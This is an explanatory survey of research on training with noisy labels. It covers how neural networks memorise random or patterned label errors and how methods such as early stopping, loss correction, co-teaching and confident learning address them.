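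The formula uses the noise rate, but the learner doesn't have to know it in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction $\tau$ of the labels, and every other rule is expected to disagree at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate among the rules in a large sample estimates the noise rate. Angluin and Laird use this in a procedure that guesses an upper limit on the noise rate of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time until the data support the guess.

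Toner and Storkey show that with more than two classes and uniform noise, the gap shrinks by the factor $1 - c\tau/(c-1)$, which also compresses the probabilities. In the dilution experiments, with $\alpha$ random labels per clean one, this factor is $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total number of labels needed should grow roughly as $(1+\alpha)^2$. Clean labels make up $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the total, so the number of clean labels needed should grow roughly in proportion to $1+\alpha$. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth.

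### Why mutual information gives a similar answer

Guan and colleagues measured the value of noisy labels by their mutual information with the truth, which is also how much a network can lower its training loss by recognising the digit. A network that ignored the pictures and gave every digit a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.303, and could only do better by distinguishing the digits.

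| MNIST labels | Lead of the true label | Lowest possible loss | Loss saved by recognising the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 2.303 |
| 80% wrong | 0.111 | 2.258 | 0.044 |
| 100 random per clean | 0.0099 | 2.3022 | 0.0004 |

With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network that classified every digit correctly would have almost the same training loss as one that had learned nothing, so training loss is a poor guide to accuracy.

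Close to the noise limit, mutual information shrinks with the square of the true label's lead, as in Angluin and Laird's formula. With two classes, one clean label carries as much information as 34 labels at 40% noise, or 138 at 45%. Angluin and Laird's factor gives 25 and 100. The figures differ because the two methods measure different things, but in both, halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

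### What the argument assumes

These results describe how much information the labels contain, but a real training method may fail to extract it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rules. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the label proportions. According to Patrini and colleagues, even mild uniform noise can leave simple models, typically linear ones, close to guessing, while flexible models withstand it if they have enough data.

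When data are limited, a flexible network can also memorize wrong labels. The argument assumes an endless supply of similar pictures with varying labels, but a real training set contains each picture once, usually with one label. A large network can then push its training loss below the minimum in the table by memorizing each picture's label.

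## If a network can memorise any labels, why does it not simply reproduce the wrong ones?

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, but it learns the patterns that many examples share before it memorises individual exceptions. It can therefore still classify new examples well, with little damage from the wrong labels, if training stops before it memorises many of them. Training until the network fits every label can leave it no more accurate than the labels themselves.

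### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result without changing the training settings. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, matched 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels and classified 0.11% of the test photographs correctly.

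Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so these networks had to memorise each picture's label. They had plenty of weights to do so. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 pictures that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception has 1.6 million.

Yet the same network scored 86% to 89% on the test set when its training labels were correct. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a puzzle for classical learning theory, which holds that a model does well on new data because it is too simple to fit noise. A model that simple would have failed to fit the random labels. Common techniques for discouraging memorisation don't explain the result either, because the network scored 86% without them.

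Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every noise level, and the test error rose steadily towards that of guessing as the noise increased. A network that had memorised all the wrong labels still benefited somewhat from the correct ones.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

The order in which a network learns explains much of this. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. During training, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

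They also trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real pictures, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When the pictures were static, how often it got each example right varied no more than chance would explain. All examples should be about equally hard for a network that memorises them one by one, so the result suggests that networks use shared patterns when there are any.

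In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a standard network on the result, and tracked the mislabelled pictures separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of these pictures, even though it had only seen them with a wrong label. Later in training, it switched to predicting the wrong labels it had been given.

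### Why shared patterns come first

Liu and colleagues prove that the same two phases occur in a simple linear classifier. Their data consist of two clusters of points in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. The direction from one cluster's centre to the other's separates the classes. Each point also deviates from its cluster's centre in its own random direction, which contains no information about its class.

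Suppose 200 of 1,000 points have the wrong label. An untrained classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every point pushes on the weights equally hard. Along the shared direction, 800 points push towards the correct rule and 200 push against it, for a net push of 600. Along one point's own direction, only that point pushes consistently. The classifier therefore learns the shared rule much faster than it memorises individual labels, and it soon assigns most mislabelled points to their true class.

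As in the MNIST example, the pushes along the shared direction cancel once the classifier's probability for the true class matches the share of correct labels, here 0.8. The classifier then gives a mislabelled point's label a probability of only 0.2, so that point pushes along its own direction four times as hard as a correctly labelled point does, and little opposes it there. The theorem assumes nearly as many dimensions as points, so the classifier has enough separate directions to eventually memorise every wrong label.

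Deep networks are harder to analyse, but *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer network. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example, even the mislabelled ones, to its true class. By the end of the second stage, it has memorised some of the wrong labels. If both classes have the same noise rate, its test error is then at least half that rate. This bound depends on an unusual test set that reuses the irrelevant parts of the training examples, so anything the network memorised about those parts contributes directly to its test error.

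The argument holds only if the errors have little in common. Errors that follow a visible pattern also share a direction, so early learning protects less against them.

### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is early stopping, or ending training before the network memorises many wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that it works for large networks under certain assumptions about the data. In the first few steps, the network fits essentially only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones requires moving the weights far from their starting values, which takes many more steps. On MNIST with uniform noise, Toner and Storkey measured 34% accuracy after full training and 88% with early stopping.

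Developers usually set aside some of the training data as a validation set and stop training when accuracy on it no longer improves. If the training labels are noisy, the validation labels usually are too. Under uniform noise, a more accurate network still tends to agree with these labels more often, though heavy noise makes the differences hard to see. With ten classes, an accuracy estimate from 5,000 noisy labels would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points at 40% noise and about 5 at 80%.

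For other kinds of noise, Toner and Storkey prove that the network that agrees most with the noisy labels need not be the most accurate. They give an example with decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests. With 42% of the labels swapped between pairs of classes, choosing the tree depth that agreed best with noisy validation labels gave 18% lower accuracy than the best depth.

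Neural networks did much better on the same data, where agreement with the noisy labels and true accuracy peaked almost together. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training matched or beat using clean ones in 93% of cases, allowing for measurement uncertainty. Toner and Storkey say their theory does not explain this success, which ended once the true label was no longer the most common one.

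Early stopping can also end training too soon. On CIFAR-10 with class-conditional noise, full training reached 84.5% accuracy and early stopping reached 83.6%. Early stopping with clean validation labels also reached 83.6%, so the problem was the stopping rule, which ended training after ten passes without improvement.

Holding out a validation set also leaves less data for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) reports 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise when 5% of the data was held out, and 77.4% when 30% was held out. The paper's own method holds out no data. It counts how many training examples receive a different prediction from one pass to the next. This number falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises when it starts to memorise wrong labels. Stopping at the first low point gave 81.6% accuracy.

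### When memorised errors do little harm

In some settings, a model can fit every wrong label and still come close to the best possible accuracy on new examples. This is called benign overfitting, and it happens only when each memorised error has almost no effect on predictions for other inputs.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in models that predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The directions in which the data vary but which are unimportant for prediction must far outnumber the training examples. The model can then use those directions to absorb the errors. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that linear classifiers overfit benignly in a much wider range of cases than earlier proofs covered.

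The known guarantees for neural networks require conditions far from those found in practice. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for two-layer networks that requires the number of input dimensions to exceed roughly $n^2 \ln n$ for $n$ examples. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, that is about 27 billion dimensions, but each picture has only 3,072.

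Karhadkar and colleagues prove that overfitting is harmful in a more realistic setting, where the number of dimensions stays fixed as the data grow. They consider the smoothest functions that pass through every noisy label. A smooth function that takes a wrong value at one point must also be wrong in a small region around it. As the data grow, these regions get smaller but there are more of them, so the total error never shrinks to zero. The theorem covers only a certain range of smoothness, and trained networks need not behave like the smoothest possible function.

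Experiments with real networks also suggest that wrong labels do lasting harm. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with varying rates of label noise and increasingly large training sets. They distinguish the three outcomes named in the title.

| Outcome | Error on new examples as the training set grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Networks stopped early |
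| Tempered | Settles between the lowest possible and guessing | Networks trained until they fit every label |
| Catastrophic | Approaches guessing, or grows without limit when predicting numbers | Regression with exactly as many parameters as examples |

When the networks fitted every label, their test error rose roughly one for one with the noise rate. With 20% of the training labels wrong, such a network would misclassify about 20% of new pictures, making it no more accurate than its labels. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example behaves the same way, because that label is wrong 20% of the time.

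### Model size and architecture

A larger network can memorise more, but wrong labels don't necessarily harm it more. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak when they are just large enough to fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports it for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise. More noise raised the peak and moved it towards larger networks, since wrong labels are harder to fit.

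One possible explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity must distort its other predictions to fit the wrong labels, while a larger one can fit them with less disruption. Arpit and colleagues suggest something similar, based on noisy MNIST data that required larger networks for the best accuracy, but they found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also found that large networks predict a memorised wrong label throughout a fairly large region around the training picture.

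Architecture matters because it affects which patterns a network learns easily. Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain network with three hidden layers, which, like the small Inception, fitted random labels perfectly. When trained on correct labels with no measures against memorisation, it scored only 52% on the test set, against 86% for Inception.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* that a network resists noise better when its structure suits the true rule more than it suits the errors. In one test, they trained a network to find the largest number of connections at any point in a graph, using a structure that mirrored the steps of that calculation. They added a random amount, 10 on average, to every training label. The network's answers were badly wrong, but its internal representations closely tracked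 the correct ones. A model can therefore learn information about the correct answers that its outputs don't show.

### Text seen once and text seen many times

Language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so pretraining resembles the early phase of these experiments more than the late one. Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data. Mallinar and colleagues trained a simple network on noisy labels for two classes of MNIST digits, and after a single pass its test error approached zero as the training set grew. When they trained the same network until it fitted every label, some error remained even as the training set grew. A false sentence that occurs once in a large corpus should therefore usually have little effect on the model's output about that subject.

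Repetition weakens this protection. If a thousand documents contain the same passage, one pass through the corpus trains the model on it a thousand times. Language models can reproduce texts that appear very often in their training data, such as common software licences, and they can memorise a widely copied falsehood in the same way.

We can't infer from small image classifiers how many repetitions a language model needs to memorise wrong labels. Language models are far larger, and a larger model may need fewer. The risk is probably higher in post-training, where developers often use much smaller datasets, sometimes labelled by a weaker model, and may make several passes over them.

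## What happens when the errors follow a pattern?

When label errors follow a pattern that a network can learn, the network mostly reproduces them, because the wrong label can be the most common one for some kinds of picture. Two training sets with the same noise rate can therefore produce networks with very different accuracy.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) compared random and clustered label errors on MNIST. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, a network classified nearly 100% of the test digits correctly. When they changed the same share in clusters of similar images, it classified only about 80% correctly, no better than the accuracy of its training labels.

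To make the clusters, they trained a network on correct labels and used its internal features to group the pictures of each digit. For each digit, they then gave every picture in one cluster the same wrong label. Their own example of this kind of error is the labeller who calls every poodle a cat. Dividing each digit into ten clusters corrupted about 10% of the labels, and dividing it into two corrupted about 50%. Across this range, accuracy fell roughly in step with the share of correct labels.

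They explain the difference by comparing a network's output with the labels of the training pictures most similar to the one it is classifying. After they redrew 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random from all ten classes, the network typically gave the true class a probability of about 0.73 and each other class about 0.03, which matches the label proportions. When the errors were concentrated in one cluster of digits, the network misclassified digits close to that cluster but classified those far from it correctly. A network with 80% accuracy can therefore be almost always right about most kinds of picture and almost always wrong about one.

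Drory and colleagues also checked this directly on CIFAR-10, where the outputs closely matched the labels of the 10 to 300 nearest training pictures. They chose the best-fitting number of neighbours separately for each picture, which makes the match look somewhat closer than it is.

### Counting votes among neighbours

A much simpler classifier, called k-nearest neighbours, makes the voting explicit. It finds the $K$ training examples most similar to a new one and answers with their most common label. Suppose each neighbour has label $j$ with probability $q_j$, independently of the others, and class 1 is correct. The probability of a right answer is then

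$$Q = \sum_{n_1 > n_j \text{ for all } j \neq 1} \frac{K!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_c!}\; q_1^{n_1} q_2^{n_2} \cdots q_c^{n_c}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of neighbours with label $j$. The sum covers every possible count in which the correct label leads. With seven neighbours, for instance, three correct votes are enough if the other four split evenly between two wrong labels.

The formula is simplest when all the errors for a class go to the same wrong label. The correct label then needs more than half the votes:

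$$Q = \sum_{n > K/2} \binom{K}{n} (1-\tau)^n\, \tau^{K-n}$$

With five neighbours and a noise rate of 20%, the chance of exactly three correct labels is 20.5%, of four 41.0% and of five 32.8%. The majority label is therefore correct 94.2% of the time.

Concentrated errors violate the assumption that neighbours' labels are wrong independently of each other. Nearly every new example then has neighbours whose labels are all correct or all wrong, so using more neighbours doesn't help. The table compares the accuracy that the formula predicts for scattered errors with the accuracy for perfectly concentrated ones.

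| Neighbours | 20% wrong, scattered | 20% wrong, concentrated | 40% wrong, scattered | 40% wrong, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80% | 68.3% | 60% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 80% | 78.7% | 60% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% | 98% | 60% |

A neural network doesn't count a fixed number of neighbours, so the formula only approximates its accuracy. Drory and colleagues plotted the predictions for several values of $K$, and the accuracy of real networks followed the same general curve as the noise increased. Their test of concentrated errors was severe because they built the clusters from the features of a trained network, which made the errors about as easy to learn as errors can be.

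The table also shows why rare kinds of example are vulnerable even to random errors. If a training set contains only five pictures of some unusual breed, a 20% noise rate gives the wrong label a majority about 6% of the time. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) showed that if a kind of example appears $l$ times among $n$, memorising its noisy labels adds an error that grows at least roughly as $l^2/n^2$ times that kind's noise rate. Errors on common kinds therefore reduce overall accuracy the most, but errors on rare kinds are harder to repair because there are few labels to average. Liu also proved that some standard corrections can produce worse results on rare examples than memorising the labels would.

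### Errors made by people

Human errors fall somewhere between purely random and perfectly concentrated. To measure how much their pattern matters, Wei and colleagues counted how often crowd workers confused each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, then generated random errors at the same rates. For example, they mislabeled trucks as cars as often as the workers had, but picked the trucks at random. They then trained the same type of network on the human labels and on the artificial ones.

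They did the same with CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes. Each picture got a label from one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then a specific class. The workers chose the wrong class for 40.2% of the pictures and the wrong group for 25.6%.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with random errors at the same class-level rates |
|---|---|---|---|
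| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker (average of three sets) | 17.7% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever one exists | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Random errors in 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point compared with training on the original labels, while the same number of human errors lowered it by about five points. The gap is widest in the third row, but that set of labels exaggerates the pattern because pictures that confuse most people are almost always mislabelled in it.

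On CIFAR-100 the gap is only about one point, no more than the variation between training runs. One likely reason is that much of the workers' confusion was between whole classes, and the artificial errors copied this pattern. Workers gave pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong name more often than the right one, so a network trained on either the human or the artificial labels would learn the wrong name. For about half of the 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found no significant sign that errors also depended on the individual picture, but with only 500 pictures per class, they could easily have missed a moderate dependence.

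### Errors that networks predict for new pictures

A network may score lower because it learned the workers' mistakes as rules, memorised them one by one, or lacked correct examples of difficult pictures. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, separated these possibilities by leaving some pictures out of training. If a network predicts the worker's wrong label for a picture it never trained on, it must have learned that error from other pictures.

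Researchers trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, using one worker's label for each picture and leaving out a different random selection of the pictures under study each time. They then repeated the procedure with artificial errors at the same class-level rates. For each label, they compared how often networks predicted it when the picture was in the training data and when it was left out. More of the human errors than the artificial ones were labels that networks usually predicted whether or not they had trained on the picture. Networks often failed to learn the artificial errors even when the mislabelled pictures were in the training set.

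The human errors that networks learned in this way formed tight groups of similar pictures. One group was deer that workers had labelled as horses, and another was aeroplanes labelled as ships or birds. Lim and colleagues note that some of the deer look like moose, so the pictures may be unusual examples of their class. They show the contrast between human and artificial errors in plots but do not quantify it, so their study is better evidence that such groups exist than of how common they are.

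They then created artificial errors in similar groups and compared them with errors on pictures near the border between two classes. With 35% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary training reached 84.4% accuracy with the border errors and 75.4% with the grouped ones. With 70% wrong, the figures were 46.6% and 27.2%. At the lower rate, the network trained on grouped errors was still about ten points more accurate than its labels, so even those errors were not perfectly learnable. At the higher rate, it was slightly less accurate than its labels.

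Data from shopping websites give a rough measure of how many real errors a network can predict. Clothing1M contains a million pictures of clothes in 14 classes, with labels taken from the surrounding text. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained a network on half of the pictures and compared its answers with the noisy labels of the other half. If the errors depended only on the true class, the best strategy would be to recognise each garment and give the most common label for its class. They estimated that answers chosen this way would differ from at least 38% of the noisy labels, whereas the network's answers differed from only 16%.

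About 38% of the labels in this dataset are wrong, yet the network agreed with 84% of the labels on pictures it had not seen. Even if it matched all of the correct labels, which make up 62% of the total, it must also have matched the wrong label on at least 22% of the pictures, which is more than half of all the errors. The 38% is an estimate from a smaller checked sample, but the true rate would have to be 16% or lower for the network to have matched no wrong labels.

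### Why early stopping helps less

Early learning protects less against errors with a pattern than against random ones. Chen and colleagues tested this with errors on difficult examples. They trained a network on correct labels, recorded its outputs throughout training, and selected the examples where its average probability for a wrong class was highest. They then relabelled each one with that wrong class and trained new networks on the altered data.

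| Wrong labels | Accuracy of the labels | Network on MNIST | Network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 75.8% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 65.8% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the networks were only about four to six points more accurate than their labels. These scores understate what early stopping could achieve, because they come from the end of training, when the networks had also memorised errors. But the best accuracy during training was also much lower than with uniform noise, and it fell less by the end, so there was less to gain from stopping early. On MNIST, accuracy began to drop very early in training. Early learning still occurred, since networks often gave a mislabelled picture's true class a high probability for a while before settling on the wrong one.

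Islam and colleagues produced patterned errors another way. They damaged pictures with blur, static, fog and similar effects, had several trained classifiers label the damaged pictures, and used those labels for training. They created 90 versions in total across CIFAR-10, MNIST and a tabular dataset, varying the kind and amount of damage.

Heavy damage to the pictures often pushed many classes towards one label. In one CIFAR-10 version with static, 49% of the labels were wrong and the share of pictures labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points. Only 24% of the pictures with that label showed frogs. Ordinary training on the undamaged pictures with these labels reached 60.6% accuracy. This was close to the 63.3% it reached on an existing benchmark with a similar noise rate, where the errors came from weak classifiers labelling clean pictures. But Co-Teaching, a method that trains mainly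 on examples with a low loss, fell from 65.8% on that benchmark to 44.9% on these labels. It relies on wrong labels being hard to fit, and many of these were easy to fit. At noise rates of 10% to 20%, the two kinds of error gave similar results.

The wrong labels in both experiments came from neural networks, and such errors may be especially easy for another network to learn. The results for human labels are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect in practice.

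### Errors from web searches

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a large study, seems to contradict all this. It found that networks are often harmed less by real errors from the web than by random ones. The study used two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars, with 196 models of car. The researchers created random errors by changing some of the labels, and web errors by keeping the labels but replacing some of the pictures with wrong results from image searches, each checked by hand by three to five people.

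The table shows the best accuracy during training, averaged over ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. Some networks started with random weights, and others had already learned from correctly labelled photographs.

| Dataset and network | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, new network | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, new network | 53.8% | 77.7% |
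| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Web errors reduced accuracy less than random errors did, most of all on Stanford Cars, though the pretrained network showed no such advantage on Mini-ImageNet. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) describes the most striking case, in which a network trained on Stanford Cars with 60% noise scored 66% with web errors and 9% with random ones.

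The two kinds of error also differ in which images they mislabel. Random errors put wrong labels on pictures of the classes in the test. A search for "ladybug", however, returns some flies and other insects that belong to none of the dataset's classes. If a network learns to call flies ladybugs, this systematic error doesn't lower its score, because the test contains no flies.

Most errors in web-collected data seem to be of this kind, which looks harmless because the picture shows something outside the class list. *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (Albert, Ortego and colleagues, 2021) reports a check of three samples of 2,000 pictures from another dataset collected by web search. On average, about 70% of the labels were correct, 24% of the pictures showed something outside the class list, and only 5% showed a different class from the list. Roughly four in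 five errors therefore could not directly teach the network to confuse one listed class with another. This fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that mislabelled pictures from outside the class list did about half as much damage as those from within it.

Another reason, Jiang and colleagues suggest, is that wrong search results resemble the right ones. A fly labelled "ladybug" can still help a network learn what small insects look like, while a random error might attach that label to a lorry. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

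The score with random errors on the cars is very low partly because that dataset is small. It has about 41 training pictures per car model, so at 60% noise only about 16 have the right label. The other 25 are spread over 195 wrong labels, so the correct label is still by far the most common. A network could still learn the right answer from this, but with so few examples of each car it probably memorised the labels instead.

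The study's results do agree with the others on early stopping. With web errors, accuracy fell much less after its peak than with random errors, and on the cars it hardly fell, so stopping early would have helped little.

### How much of an error a network reproduces

The experiments suggest that a network reproduces an error to the extent that the error is predictable from the input. As a wrong label becomes more common among similar examples, the network gradually gives it a higher probability, but its top answer switches only once the wrong label is the most common.

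The pattern must also be detectable from the network's inputs. If a labeller makes mistakes only on Friday afternoons, but nothing in the photographs shows when they were labelled, the errors act like random ones. If the data included the time of each label, a network could learn the pattern, given enough examples to distinguish it from chance.

By this measure, the crowd workers' errors on CIFAR-10 were partly predictable. A network trained on one worker's labels beat the workers by about three points, but it would have beaten them by almost nine if the errors had been random and occurred at the same rates.

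## Can training correct for wrong labels without knowing the truth?

Training can correct for many wrong labels, but every method has to assume something about the errors. For example, a method might assume that the error rates are known, or that different labellers make independent mistakes. If all the labellers consistently make the same mistake, no method can detect it from their labels alone.

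### Correcting the loss

Loss correction uses the transition matrix, which gives the probability of each training label for each true class. Patrini and colleagues describe a forward and a backward version. Suppose a labeller calls 60% of dogs "cat" and never mislabels a cat. With dogs in the first row and the label "dog" in the first column, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

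For a clear picture of a dog, a network trained in the ordinary way gives probabilities of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", so it answers "cat". Forward correction adds a step between the network's output and the loss. If the network gives a probability $p$ that the picture shows a dog, the training program uses the matrix to calculate the probability that the labeller would write each label, which is $0.4p$ for "dog" and $1-0.4p$ for "cat". It computes the loss from these probabilities. Clear pictures of dogs carry the label "dog" 40% of the time, so the loss is lowest when $0.4p = 0.4$, which means $p = 1$. After training, the program removes the extra step, and the network answers "dog".

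Forward correction can therefore recover the true label even when it is not the most common one. It fails only if the matrix has no inverse, for example when the labeller writes "cat" as often on dogs as on cats.

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix:

$$T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -1.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ and $\ell_{\text{cat}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels, an example labelled "dog" now has a loss of $2.5\,\ell_{\text{dog}} - 1.5\,\ell_{\text{cat}}$, and an example labelled "cat" keeps its loss of $\ell_{\text{cat}}$. The average over pictures of dogs is

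$$0.4\,(2.5\,\ell_{\text{dog}} - 1.5\,\ell_{\text{cat}}) + 0.6\,\ell_{\text{cat}} = \ell_{\text{dog}}$$

which is the loss that correct labels would give. The individual losses vary widely, however. If the network gives "dog" 0.9, the loss is −3.19 for a picture labelled "dog" and 2.30 for one labelled "cat", although they average 0.11. Forward correction usually worked better in experiments. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical problems or makes the loss harder to minimise.

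They tested both versions on artificial errors that labeled examples from each affected class as one similar class. The errors affected half the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and every class in CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Wrong labels in affected classes | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
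| MNIST | 60% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

At 20% noise, the true label is still the most common, so correction adds little. At 60% noise, correction with the true matrix recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, since the same networks scored 87.8%, 97.9% and 68.5% with clean labels. Correction with the estimated matrix is much less reliable.

To estimate the matrix, Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. They then look for a "perfect example" of each class, a picture that certainly belongs to it, among the pictures to which the network gives that class's label with high probability. They use the network's output for that picture as the class's row in the matrix. This goes wrong when a label is more common on another class than on its own. In the harder CIFAR-10 test, 60% of dogs were labeled "cat" and 60% of cats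 were labeled "dog", so the best candidates for a perfect example of a cat were pictures of dogs. This probably explains much of the lost accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 test, every class had this problem.

Newer estimators still need similar assumptions. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) uses only noisy labels, but it assumes that errors depend only on the true class and that each label is more common in its own class than in any other.

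### Training on examples with low loss

Sample selection treats examples with a low loss as probably labelled correctly and trains mainly on those, without needing the matrix. It relies on early learning, because mislabelled examples tend to have a high loss only until the network memorises them.

The best-known version is co-teaching, which trains two networks. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. If a network chose its own examples, it would tend to reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching keeps a fixed fraction of each batch, so the user needs a rough idea of the noise rate.

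A later method, DivideMix, also uses two networks, but it sorts the pictures once per pass through the data and uses the spread of their losses to estimate how many to trust. It removes the labels from the suspicious pictures and continues to learn from the pictures themselves instead of discarding them.

An unusual but correctly labelled example can also have a high loss, and a mislabelled one can have a low loss if the network has learned the error. Islam and colleagues found that co-teaching could either help or hurt on CIFAR-10. When imperfect classifiers had mislabelled 19% of the pictures, co-teaching reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for plain training. When 58% of the labels were wrong because they were based on heavily pixelated pictures, co-teaching reached 27.1%, compared with 46.5% for plain training, probably because co-teaching kept wrong labels that were easy to learn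 and dropped correct ones.

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many ways of detecting wrong labels and found that none was best in every setting. The most reliable method averages the network's probabilities for an example over all of training, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. These averages include outputs from early in training, before the network memorised the given label.

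### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning produces a list of probably wrong labels for people to check. It splits the data into parts and predicts class probabilities for each part using a model trained on the others, so that no model has memorised the labels it is used to check. For each class, it then sets a threshold equal to the average probability predicted for that class on examples with that label. If pictures labelled "cat" receive an average probability of 0.7 for "cat", and a picture labelled "dog" receives 0.8 for "cat", confident learning counts that picture as a mislabelled cat. The counts for each pair of classes also give an estimate of how often labellers confuse them.

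*Confident Learning* (2019), which introduced the method, reports label problems in ImageNet, MNIST and a collection of Amazon reviews. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied it to well-known test sets and had people check the results. This check is needed because the model's probabilities are imprecise. The method misses a mislabelled example if the probability of its true class falls just below the threshold, and it can flag a correct label if the probability of another class mistakenly exceeds that class's threshold.

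A recent audit suggests that confident learning can miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed all 40,000 test pages in a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. Confident learning, applied with eleven models, estimated an error rate of only 2.0% to 6.0%, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. One likely reason is that the models had learned some of the errors from similar ones in their training data. After the auditors corrected the labels and retrained the models, confident learning still flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the remaining pages, so some of its flags may be false alarms.

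### Using several labellers

If several people label each example, their disagreements show who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), whose work Guan and colleagues call foundational, give each labeller a separate transition matrix and estimate all the matrices together with the true labels:

1. Start with a guess at each true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each labeller gives each label to each class. These counts fill in the labeller's matrix. Also count how common each class is.
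3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true class for every example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by these probabilities, until the results stop changing.

For an example that labeller $k$ has labelled $l_k$, step 3 uses

$$P(\text{true class } i \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_i \prod_k T^{(k)}_{i,\,l_k}$$

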